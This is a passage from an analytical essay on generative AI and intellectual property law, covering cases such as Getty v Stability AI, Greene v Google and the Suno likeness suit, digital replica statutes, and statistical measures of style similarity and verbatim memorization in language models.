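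A good control therefore keeps everything the defendant is entitled to use and removes only what the plaintiff can object to. Courts do something similar when they filter unprotected material out of two computer programs before comparing them. Both methods require someone to decide which shared features anyone may use, and that question can't be settled by a survey.

Although much has been written about surveys, only about a fifth of the opinions in Beebe's sample discussed one.

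### Resemblance that confuses nobody

Federal law also protects famous marks against dilution, which is harm to a mark's distinctiveness or reputation, whether or not anyone is confused or the companies compete. One kind, blurring, weakens a mark's distinctiveness. Even if no buyer of a Kodak piano thought the camera company had made it, the name would stop bringing one company to mind if enough unrelated businesses used it. The other kind, tarnishment, harms a mark's reputation through an unflattering association.

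A rule against dilution is closer to a plain ban on resemblance than a rule against confusion is, so Congress limited it to famous marks, meaning those that the general consuming public across the United States widely recognizes. A court considering blurring may ask whether the defendant intended to create an association with the famous mark, but the owner doesn't have to prove intent.

Parody is a difficult case for rules against resemblance, because a parody has to remind people of its target. VIP Products sells a dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. The toy's label reads "43% Poo by Vol." in place of the whiskey's alcohol content. The Ninth Circuit had sided with VIP because the toy was humorous. It applied a test, from a 1989 dispute over a film title, that gives expressive works wide freedom to use other people's marks.

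In Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this test doesn't apply when a company uses the disputed mark as a brand for its own goods. It also held that calling a product a parody doesn't exempt such use from a dilution claim. Parody can still make confusion less likely, since people don't usually expect a company to make fun of itself.

Jack Daniel's had a survey in which 29% of people were confused, which would ordinarily be strong evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that such surveys can mislead in parody cases, because people may assume that a parody needs the target's permission. Their answers would then partly reflect their beliefs about the law. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled in 2025 that the toy was not likely to confuse buyers but still broke a separate rule against tarnishing the whiskey's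 reputation.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images puts a translucent watermark bearing its name, or that of its iStock brand, across the pictures on its websites, and removes it for customers who pay. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on many of these pictures and sometimes generated images with the watermark on them. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court had to decide whether those watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks.

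Getty had also alleged that Stability AI copied millions of photographs to train the model, and that some outputs reproduced them. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Smith still found that the model could not have generated Getty's watermark unless its training data included pictures that carried it, which was strong evidence of copying. But Getty won only under trademark law, which doesn't require proof of copying.

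Getty first had to show that at least one person in Britain had come across a watermark in ordinary use. Its own experiments helped little, because many used Getty's captions as prompts, and Smith found no evidence that real users did this. She gave more weight to prompts containing "news photo", which tended to produce the Getty Images watermark, and "vector art", which produced iStock's. Complaints from users also helped, including one from a user who had found a prompt that put an iStock watermark on well over half of the resulting images.

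Stability relied on tests in which 1,525 prompts to version 2 of the model produced only one watermarked image, which had two very distorted watermarks. Smith was not persuaded, with good reason. Even if none of the images had been watermarked, the true rate could plausibly have been about 1 in 500. By one estimate, users of Stability's official channels were making two million images a day, so that rate would mean about 4,000 watermarked images daily.

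Nobody measured the real rate. Stability held 243 million images that users had generated on DreamStudio, its website for the public, but Getty decided not to ask for them after Stability's lawyers said that transferring and storing them would be slow and very expensive. The results differed by version:

| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermarks | Getty Images watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Infringed | Some appeared, but no finding of infringement |
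| 2.0 and 2.1 | No evidence of any in real use | Infringed, for version 2.1 |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence of any in real use | No evidence of any in real use |

Stability had filtered the training data for the later versions, and Smith inferred that the filtering had worked well enough to prevent watermarks in ordinary use.

English trademark law requires likely confusion under its rule for similar marks, but not under its rule for identical marks on identical goods. An iStock watermark on a generated picture of spaceships infringed under both rules. A Getty watermark on a generated picture of a Japanese temple garden infringed only under the rule for similar marks because, as the law firm CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, the model had written "imaiges".

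English judges ask how the average consumer would perceive a mark. This consumer is reasonably well-informed and careful, but remembers the real mark imperfectly. Confusion among a significant proportion of the public is enough, even if many others would not be fooled. For ordinary goods, judges can rely on their own experience. Smith assessed confusion without a survey or percentage.

Smith distinguished three groups of users: people who downloaded the model, programmers who reached it through Stability's developer platform, and people who used DreamStudio. She found that many DreamStudio users would think Getty had supplied the image or had some business arrangement with Stability. The more technical users would know that watermarks came from the training data, but a significant proportion of them would infer that Getty had licensed its pictures for training.

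That is a plausible guess about what people would think, but it makes confusion depend partly on their beliefs about the law. Someone who assumes that training requires a licence will take the watermark as a sign that Stability had one, while someone who thinks developers can train on anything online will not. Sotomayor's worry about parody surveys applies here too.

Getty also claimed, unsuccessfully, that the watermarks diluted and tarnished its marks and gave Stability an unfair advantage. Unlike American law, English law requires a change in consumers' economic behavior, or a serious likelihood of one, before a court can find dilution. Getty suggested that people would use Stable Diffusion to avoid paying for its photographs. Smith pointed out that anyone who tried this and got a watermark would still have an unusable picture. On tarnishment, CMS notes that there was no real-world evidence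 from Britain of Getty-style watermarks on pornographic or violent images.

Smith called her findings in Getty's favor "both historic and extremely limited in scope", as they rested on a few images from old models. In most trademark cases the disputed sign looks the same every time, so a ruling on one example covers the rest. Stable Diffusion produced a different version of the watermark each time, from a near-perfect copy to a gray smudge, so Smith could not assume that other watermarks infringed because these did. She also declined to rule on passing off, an older English claim against misrepresenting one's goods as someone else's, and awarded no additional damages.

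Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the model's parameters, or weights, were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, even briefly, and that these weights never had.

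The Getty ruling conflicts less with the Munich decision on song lyrics than it appears to, because Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, whereas the Munich court inferred that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. If an English court heard evidence that a model had memorized pictures, it might reach a different result without rejecting Smith's reading of the statute.

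In a ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the model weights because the point was new and important, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. By then Stability had retired all the models concerned. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal, so the judge's view of model weights may not be final.

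### Articles that never existed

Getty's watermarks came from real photographs, but chatbots also invent newspaper articles and attribute them to real publishers, which leaves no original to compare with the output. When The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, it gave the example of a model that had cited a nonexistent Times article linking orange juice to a form of cancer. Copyright law does not prohibit this, because the invented text copies none of the newspaper's expression.

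The Times argued that false attributions dilute its trademarks. In April 2025 Judge Stein allowed a similar claim by the Daily News and other newspapers to proceed. The publishers suing Cohere relied on likely confusion rather than dilution. In their example, Cohere's model was asked for a Guardian report about survivors of the October 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, and it produced text under The Guardian's name that mixed up the attack with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. In November 2025 the court refused to dismiss the trademark claims, but it didn't decide whether readers had been confused.

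The argument seems strong when a reader asks for an article and gets a complete text presented as the publisher's own. The reader has little reason to doubt who wrote it, and putting a false name on goods is the oldest kind of trademark wrong. The argument is weaker when a chatbot mentions an imaginary article in a longer answer. A business can normally use a newspaper's name to refer to the newspaper, and a false statement about what The Times reported doesn't necessarily suggest that The Times supplied the chatbot's answer.

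The publishers need the output and evidence of how readers understand it, but not training records or proof of access, because the rule applies however the resemblance arose. They also have to show that they own a mark and that a definable group of people in a particular market would be misled. A novelist whose plot turns up in a chatbot's story usually can't show this, because a plot doesn't tell buyers who published the book.

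The rule is also hard to apply before anyone has seen the output. A filter can easily find the words "The Guardian" in an answer, but blocking every use would also stop the chatbot from accurately citing the newspaper. For images, a developer would have to predict how users will react to marks that differ each time the model generates them. In Getty's case, a court decided that question for three images more than three years after the first of the models was released.

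## Imitation of a person's voice, likeness or style

An imitation can violate a person's right of publicity even if it fools nobody, whereas a trademark owner usually has to show that buyers are likely to be confused. In the United States the right comes mostly from state law, so its scope varies by state. Three Ninth Circuit decisions applying California law extended it from photographs and recordings to imitations.

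In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler's version of "Do You Want to Dance" for a Ford commercial, but Midler's agent refused. The agency had a licence to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to match Midler's record as closely as she could. The commercial didn't include Midler's name, picture or recordings. In Midler v. Ford (1988), the court held that a company commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

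California also has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, on commercial use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness. It didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. California therefore has one rule against using somebody's actual voice and a separate, judge-made rule against imitating it. The imitation rule can apply even if no recording of the person was used, but resemblance alone isn't enough, because the imitation has to be deliberate. If the agency had hired Hedwig without thinking of Midler, the decision would not have covered the commercial, however alike the two women sounded.

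Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials. In 1988 an agency working for Frito-Lay made a radio advertisement for Doritos with a jingle modeled on his song "Step Right Up". Stephen Carter, who sang it, had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate him very well. The trial judge told jurors that a voice is distinctive if its qualities identify it with a particular singer, and that the imitation had to be good enough for people who knew Waits's voice to believe he was singing. The jury awarded $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992).

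Frito-Lay had wanted the judge to tell the jury that anyone may imitate a singer's style. The appeals court thought the instructions were adequate because they mentioned only voice. But voice and style are hard to separate here, since much of what makes Waits recognizable is the way he growls and slurs his words, which could count as either one.

White v. Samsung (1992) went further by allowing a claim over an advertisement that only evoked a person. The advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewelry beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, and Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not a "likeness" under the statute, but that the advertisement could still violate the judge-made right because it clearly evoked her identity. When the court declined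 to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the decision let celebrities stop advertisers from merely reminding people of them. His objection is a good one because most of the resemblance was to White's job. Without the letter board, the robot could have represented any number of glamorous women.

All three plaintiffs had to be identifiable. Midler and Waits also had to show that their voices were distinctive and well known, and that the imitation was deliberate. These requirements matter a great deal for an AI voice that may have come from someone other than the plaintiff.

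### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news program on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI hosts, one male and one female. Journalists and users told Greene that the male host sounded like him. Friends, colleagues and listeners assumed he had licensed his voice, according to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*. He sued Google in a California state court in January 2026.

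*Complaint* (Greene, 2026) quotes two reviews as evidence that people noticed the likeness. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, thought one host "sounded eerily like" Greene. The other review, from the travel site Web in Travel, compared the hosts' flow and cadence to "your typical NPR explainer" and did not mention Greene. The Poynter review is good evidence that Greene was identifiable. The Web in Travel review helps Google at least as much as it helps Greene, because he has no exclusive right to talk like an NPR host.

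Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that Google calls the allegations baseless. A spokesperson said a paid professional actor supplied the voice.

Greene consulted a forensic software company, which compared the AI host's voice with recordings from his programs. On a scale from −100% to 100%, the company reported a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the AI on his voice. It treats a score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. Its chief executive was confident that Google had used Greene's voice.

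The measurement does not support so strong a conclusion. Speaker-recognition programs typically turn each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, then score how similar two lists are. A score of 60 on such a scale is not a 60% probability. More importantly, the score could be high whether Google trained on Greene's broadcasts or hired an actor who happens to sound like him. To distinguish the two, an expert would need to know how often scores this high occur in each situation, and Greene gives no such figures.

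Coincidental matches are also easier to find than they seem. Suppose that one American man in 2,000 would score above 50 against the AI host even if Google had never used his voice. Among 10,000 male broadcasters, about five would score that high. The company that tested Greene did so because listeners had already noticed that he sounded similar, so a high score mostly confirms what they had said.

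The company compared the AI host with other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity. This makes it less likely that the program was just detecting an NPR manner of speaking. But a small group of hosts can't show how rare such a match would be among professional voice actors, who are the more relevant group if Google hired one.

Google's own records would be much better evidence. If it produces the actor's recordings, experts can compare them with the AI host too. A far closer match to the actor than to Greene would support Google's account of where the voice came from. It wouldn't show why Google chose that actor, so Greene would also want the casting instructions and internal messages. These are the main possibilities under California law:

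| How Google got the voice | Section 3344 | The rule in Midler |
|---|---|---|
| It trained on recordings of Greene | Arguably applies | Applies if Google meant to imitate him |
| It hired an actor to sound like Greene | Probably doesn't apply, because the voice is the actor's | Applies |
| It hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Even where the table lists Midler as applicable, Greene would have to show that his voice is distinctive and widely known, and persuade the court to treat a broadcaster like a professional singer.

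Google had its own reason to present the dispute as one about copying, because the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are really copyright claims. In March 2026 it moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was essentially complaining that it had copied his recordings. Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court in July. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he reasoned that the claims concerned NotebookLM's output rather than its training data, and that copyright doesn't cover a voice. Google also argued that Midler involved a human mimic, but Breyer replied that the decision concerned imitating voices in general.

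Greene alleges at length that Google trained on his broadcasts, but he avoided copyright preemption because his claims don't depend on that allegation. He pleaded that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". A performer with clear proof that a company used a recording can be worse off. In Laws v. Sony (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a singer's claim over a sample of her recorded voice.

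Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that in October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss. Greene, the former host, can now pursue his claims, but he hasn't yet had to prove where the voice came from or that Google meant to imitate him.

### OpenAI's Sky voice

A similar dispute two years earlier never led to a ruling. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a conversational version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, which reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day. Johansson said Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and she had declined. OpenAI withdrew Sky after she called it "eerily similar" to her own voice, according to KSL's *Tokyo court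 grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*.

OpenAI said that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice. The Washington Post reported that the company had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson, and that nobody had asked her to imitate Johansson. In Midler's case, by contrast, the agency hired a mimic after she had refused. Altman's post suggests that he welcomed the association with the film, but it is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI chose the actress.

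NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with Johansson and about 600 other actresses. They found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than 98% of the others. The remaining 2% is about 12 actresses, and Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson did. A rule based on the score alone could give several actresses a claim to the same voice. It could also let Johansson stop another woman from selling recordings of her own natural speech, which is hard to justify if nobody chose that woman for sounding like Johansson.

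### The Tsuda ruling in Tokyo

Japan has no statute giving people rights in their voices. Its Supreme Court recognized publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012, and the Tokyo District Court extended the principle to voices on September 30, 2026. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor known for his deep baritone, had asked the court to have more than 180 TikTok videos about urban legends and the paranormal removed. An anonymous account had narrated them with an AI voice resembling his. The account had over 200,000 subscribers, and viewers often commented on the resemblance.

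The defence argued that the AI voice only sounded like Tsuda's, but Judge Aya Takahashi said that a voice, like a portrait, symbolises an individual's personality. KSL reports her view that using a voice without permission infringes publicity rights when there is an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal. Like the rule in Midler, this one depends on what the user meant to do with the likeness and doesn't require the use of a recording.

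Tsuda still lost, because the account had already closed and there was nothing left to remove. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) adds that the court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. The ruling therefore gives other actors a rule to cite but doesn't settle how similar a voice has to be. The closest thing to further guidance is the Japan Actors' Union's explainer on a draft report by a Ministry of Justice study group. According to the explainer, a character's name alone can point to a particular voice actor, and labeling a clip "AI" or "unofficial" doesn't make it acceptable.

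### Isbell v. Suno

The songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, the AI music generator, in a Massachusetts federal court on August 31, 2026. They accuse it of using musicians' identities to sell its service, under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, describe what happened when someone typed in a musician's name and nothing else:

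| Name typed in | What Suno produced |
|---|---|
| Guy Forsyth, a blues musician | A blues-rock song called "Guy Forsyth", with a picture of a smoky room |
| Ed Calle, a jazz saxophonist | Two Latin jazz songs called "Ed Calle", with pictures of a saxophone and palm trees |
| Jon Langford, who mixes punk and country | Punk-country songs called "Jon Langford", with pictures of old boots |
| Buddy Guy, a Chicago blues guitarist | "Stone Blues in My Shoes", a slow electric blues with a male singer |

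The suit also cites an Isbell-style song called "Paper Bell", according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026). The musicians contend that because the prompt contained only the musician's name, anything in the song that identifies the musician must come from how Suno built and trained its system. They don't argue that any of these songs reproduces a recording.

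Suno had said that it doesn't label its training data with artists' names and that filters "block or prevent" their use in prompts. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Suno said in its motion to dismiss that its system replaces names with descriptions of a genre. This would explain how typing a supposedly filtered name could still produce a song. A program trained on ordinary text that describes Guy Forsyth as a blues musician could replace his name with "swampy blues-rock" before the music model receives the request. The music model would not need to have stored anything about Forsyth.

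The musicians' examples can't rule this out, because most of the features they list are genres, instruments and stock imagery. A saxophone under palm trees would suit many saxophonists from Florida. The Buddy Guy example is stronger, because Isbell and colleagues allege that the singer's timbre and phrasing evoke Guy's. But a description such as "raw electric Chicago blues" might also produce that resemblance.

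To separate the two explanations, someone could generate a few hundred songs from Buddy Guy's name and a few hundred from the genre description alone, then ask blues listeners who each singer reminds them of. If they named Guy equally often for both sets, his name would have added nothing beyond the genre. If they named him much more often for the first set, Suno's account of the translation would be incomplete.

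The musicians would still have a claim about their names, which the right of publicity protects regardless of how the music sounds. They allege that Suno encourages paid marketing partners to advertise what the system can do with a musician's name. Suno responds that the user, not the company, types the prompt. Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno also argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech. That argument is persuasive for a reviewer who writes that a song sounds like Buddy Guy, but less so for advertising that uses Guy's name to sell subscriptions, so a good deal depends on what Suno's partners published.

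Copyright law could also preempt the musicians' claims. Like Greene, they can avoid preemption most easily when they object to the system's output. Their objections to Suno's scraping and training are more likely to be preempted because they resemble copyright claims. The musicians have also sued under an Illinois biometric data law. That claim depends on whether Suno extracted voiceprints from recordings, not on whether its songs sound like anyone.

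Nine days after the musicians sued, Suno released v6. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, which Universal and Sony dispute in their copyright suit. On November 24 the musicians filed an amended complaint alleging that v6 still imitates named artists. If Suno is right about the training, the claim over v6 could show whether a publicity claim can succeed without unlicensed copying. A record label can often license a singer's recordings, but that may not settle the publicity claim, because the musicians argue that performers keep the rights to their identities unless they license them separately.

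*16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the amended complaint added sixteen more acts, including The Chicks. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on November 25 "in light of the amended complaint". An amended complaint replaces the old one, so the motion attacked a document that was no longer in force, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new version.

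### Laws on digital replicas

Legislators have started writing rules specifically for cloned voices and faces. Tennessee was first with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationally. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to its copyright act that would protect everyone, famous or not, and planned for it to take effect on March 31, 2026.

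They differ most in how they treat sound-alikes:

| | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A voice that people can readily identify with a particular person, whether real or simulated; also photographs and likenesses | A highly realistic computer-generated voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify as a particular person's | A realistic, digitally generated imitation of someone's voice, appearance or other personal characteristics |
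| A human mimic | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An AI voice from an actor who happens to sound similar | Unclear, because it may not count as a simulation | Possibly covered | Unclear, because it may not count as an imitation |

The ELVIS Act covers simulated voices as well as real ones, which removes a difficulty that Midler faced under California's statute. The NO FAKES bill does not cover human mimics, so under it Ula Hedwig could sing a jingle that an AI system could not. A legislator might defend this distinction by arguing that software can produce far more imitations at far lower cost, but the audience hears the same thing either way.

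The bill's definition would arguably cover Sky if enough people readily identified the voice as Johansson's, even though another woman recorded it. But liability requires knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the material is an unauthorized replica. A company that honestly relied on its actor's contract might therefore escape liability at first, but it would find it harder to argue that it didn't know after the famous person complained.

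The ELVIS Act also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. This description fits a website that sells clones of named singers but fits Suno poorly, since most of what a general music generator does has nothing to do with any particular singer. All three texts have exceptions for uses such as parody or satire, though the exceptions differ.

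None of them sets a numerical threshold. "Readily identifiable" leaves open how many listeners must recognize the person, and whether they should be fans or members of the general public. A survey could help, but only with a suitable control. For a cloned newsreader, the control should be another newsreader with a similar accent and manner, because comparison with a random voice would attribute to Greene features that newsreaders share.

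### How far the law protects style

A style is harder to define than a voice. Lawyers often say that copyright doesn't protect style, and Suno relies on a similar principle. Benjamin Sobel argues in *Elements of Style* (2024) that this is too simple, because some of what people call style is expression that copyright already protects.

In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), the judge found that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed the copyright in a well-known *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg. The cover showed a few Manhattan blocks in detail, with the rest of the world shrunk to a strip beyond the Hudson River, and the poster used a similar view looking the other way. The judge treated the whimsical, sketchy style that the two pictures shared as one ingredient of expression, which supports Sobel's point that a court needn't ignore style. But the poster also had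 closely similar buildings, lettering and perspective, so the case doesn't show that drawing an unrelated subject in Steinberg's manner would infringe.

There is a strong case for leaving people free to imitate a style. A copyright in a picture covers that picture and things substantially like it, while a right over a style would cover an unlimited number of works that its owner would never have made. It would also be hard to say who owned most styles. Buddy Guy learned a good deal from the older guitarist Guitar Slim, who had influences of his own. If each of them could forbid imitation, Guy might have needed a licence to play electric blues, and few people could play it without one.

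The main argument for limiting this freedom is that it developed when imitation took skill and time. A painter who spends years learning another painter's manner usually ends up with something of their own and can make only so many pictures, while a model can produce thousands in a day. That may justify some protection against the economic harm, but the boundaries of a style are still just as hard to state.

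#### Scoring visual style

Somepalli and colleagues tried to measure style directly in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). They collected about 512,000 pictures whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 styles, many of them artists' names. They then trained a neural network to convert each picture into a vector, or list of numbers, pushing the vectors of pictures with a shared style label closer together and those of other pictures further apart. They also trained it on flipped and resized versions of the same picture so that it would learn to ignore some changes of layout.

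The resulting vectors are called style descriptors. To compare pictures with descriptors *a* and *b*, a program calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. If *a* is (3, 4) and *b* is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. If *b* is (4, −3), it is 0. Real descriptors have hundreds of entries, and nobody chooses what each one means. A user can also average the descriptors of an artist's works and compare a generated picture's descriptor with that average.

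Somepalli and colleagues tested the method on a collection of paintings by more than 1,000 artists. For roughly two paintings in three, the most similar painting by this measure was by the same artist, compared with about one in a thousand by chance. For the rest, another artist's work came closest. Some of those errors are reasonable, since works by painters in the same movement can look very alike.

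The score also depends on the captions used to train the network. If most pictures labeled "Monet" show ponds and gardens, the network may treat water lilies as part of his style and score an unrelated painter's pond too high for similarity to his work. Somepalli and colleagues tried to separate style from subject, but no training method can do so completely when an artist keeps painting the same things. A developer could use the score to flag pictures for review, but an automatic test would need a threshold, and no value of cosine similarity corresponds to protected expression.

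#### Imitating fifty authors

For writing, the best evidence comes from an experiment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) commissioned passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Writers trained in creative writing programs produced one set, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced others. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which.

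The AI systems first worked from prompts containing instructions and examples. The researchers later fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on individual authors' complete works. They reported the experts' preferences as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference between human and AI writing and a higher number favors the AI:

| How the AI imitated the author | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
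|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

The experts strongly preferred the human imitations to those from a prompted AI, but preferred the AI imitations after fine-tuning. The shift was much larger for style than for quality. Ordinary readers had mixed views of the prompted passages, and their preferences also shifted toward the AI passages after fine-tuning. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers attribute much of the shift in readers' preferences to the disappearance of typical features of AI writing, such as clichés.

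Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimated to be 99.7% less than a professional writer would charge. That figure leaves out the work of turning short passages into a publishable book. The experiment didn't test whether a model could sustain an author's style for 300 pages, or whether anyone would buy the result instead of the author's next novel. Still, it makes the worry that imitating a style could hurt an author's income much more concrete than it was when only a skilled writer could produce a convincing imitation.

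It also shows that a ban on stylistic resemblance would fit that worry poorly. The human writers set out to imitate the same authors, so a ban that ignored how the resemblance arose would cover their passages too. A rule against training on an author's books without permission would cover the version of ChatGPT that did best but not the human writers. But to apply that rule, someone would have to establish what the model was trained on, and a passage that imitates an author without repeating any sentences gives little direct evidence of that.

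## Inferring copying from a model's output

If a model's output repeats several of an author's sentences word for word, that is strong evidence that the model trained on them, because it would hardly ever produce them by chance. The evidence is stronger when the passage is longer or harder to guess. An imitation of the author's style is not such strong evidence.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To test for memorization, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and compare what it produces with the other 50 (the suffix).

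### Four measures of memorization

The simplest measure is verbatim extraction. The program picks the likeliest token at every step, which researchers call greedy decoding, and the output has to match the suffix exactly:

verbatim extraction = 1 if output = suffix, otherwise 0

Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, though, so a passage can fail this test and still turn up often in practice. Probabilistic extraction measures the chance of getting the exact suffix. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the suffix's tokens, each calculated from all the text before it:

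P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a passage as extracted if this chance is at least 1 in 1,000. In one of their examples, Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, has a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Greedy decoding doesn't produce the exact text because a slightly different version is more likely, at 14.8%.

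Near-verbatim extraction includes those different versions, by adding up the chances of every output close enough to the suffix:

P(near-verbatim) = sum of P(v) over every output v within d edits of the suffix

Cooper and colleagues allow five edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Allowing these edits raises the figure for the *Gatsby* passage from 14.3% to at least 71.6%.

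Counterfactual memorization compares models that had an item in their training data with models that did not:

memorization of x = average score on x with x in training − average score on x without it

The score might be how often a model completes the item correctly. If models trained on a passage complete it 80% of the time and the others do so 5% of the time, its counterfactual memorization is 75 percentage points. This measure fits a copying rule best, since it isolates the effect of the protected work on the output. But calculating it requires retraining large models, which a plaintiff can't do and a developer rarely would. It can also mislead when the training data contain many copies of a work, such as a famous speech, because removing one copy changes almost nothing.

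### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose a model has never seen a passage and has a 0.3 chance of guessing each token correctly. Its chance of guessing 50 in a row is 0.3^50, or about 7 in 10^27. Even a billion attempts would have about a 7 in 10^18 chance of producing one match.

The odds formula for inferring copying between songwriters also applies to a model's output. If the odds that the model had memorized the passage were one in a million before a match, and a model that had memorized it would reproduce it half the time, the odds of memorization after a match are about 7 × 10^19 to 1.

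Shorter matches are far less convincing. At the same 0.3 per token, the chance of guessing ten tokens in a row is about 6 in a million, so someone who tried a million passages should expect about six accidental matches. Formulaic text is a problem at any length, because 0.3 is much too low for it. If each token of a standard software licence had a 0.95 chance of being guessed, a model that had never seen that licence would complete 50 tokens of it about one time in 13.

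When a text is widely quoted, it is hard to tell which source a model learned it from. Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that finished training before the novel came out can complete those lines, because it learned the poem elsewhere. Its ability to complete them is good evidence that it memorized the poem but no evidence that it copied the novel.

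### Measuring how predictable text is

Researchers don't have to assume a figure like 0.3. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model completes text that it can't have memorized. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from later entries, gave the model 50 tokens of each and used greedy decoding:

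| Length of suffix | Exact matches, training text | Estimated false-positive rate, from later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive rate estimates how often the model would exactly match text that it can't have memorized. To be cautious, the estimate adds one to the number of matches the model made among the later passages. For ten-token suffixes, predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token suffixes, the model matched only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

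To judge one disputed passage, they rank its probability against those of comparable passages from outside the training data, called controls:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

If none of 5,000 controls scores as high as the disputed passage, the p-value is 1/5,001, or 0.02%. An unmemorized passage of the same kind would score that high about once in 5,000 times. That error rate applies to a single passage, so an expert witness who tested 10,000 passages at this level should expect about two false positives even if the model had memorized none of them.

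The comparison also shows when a test measures something other than memorization. When Cooper and colleagues gave a version of OLMo 2 passages to repeat back, it succeeded with 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of later ones, so a match is not evidence of memorization if the user supplied the text.

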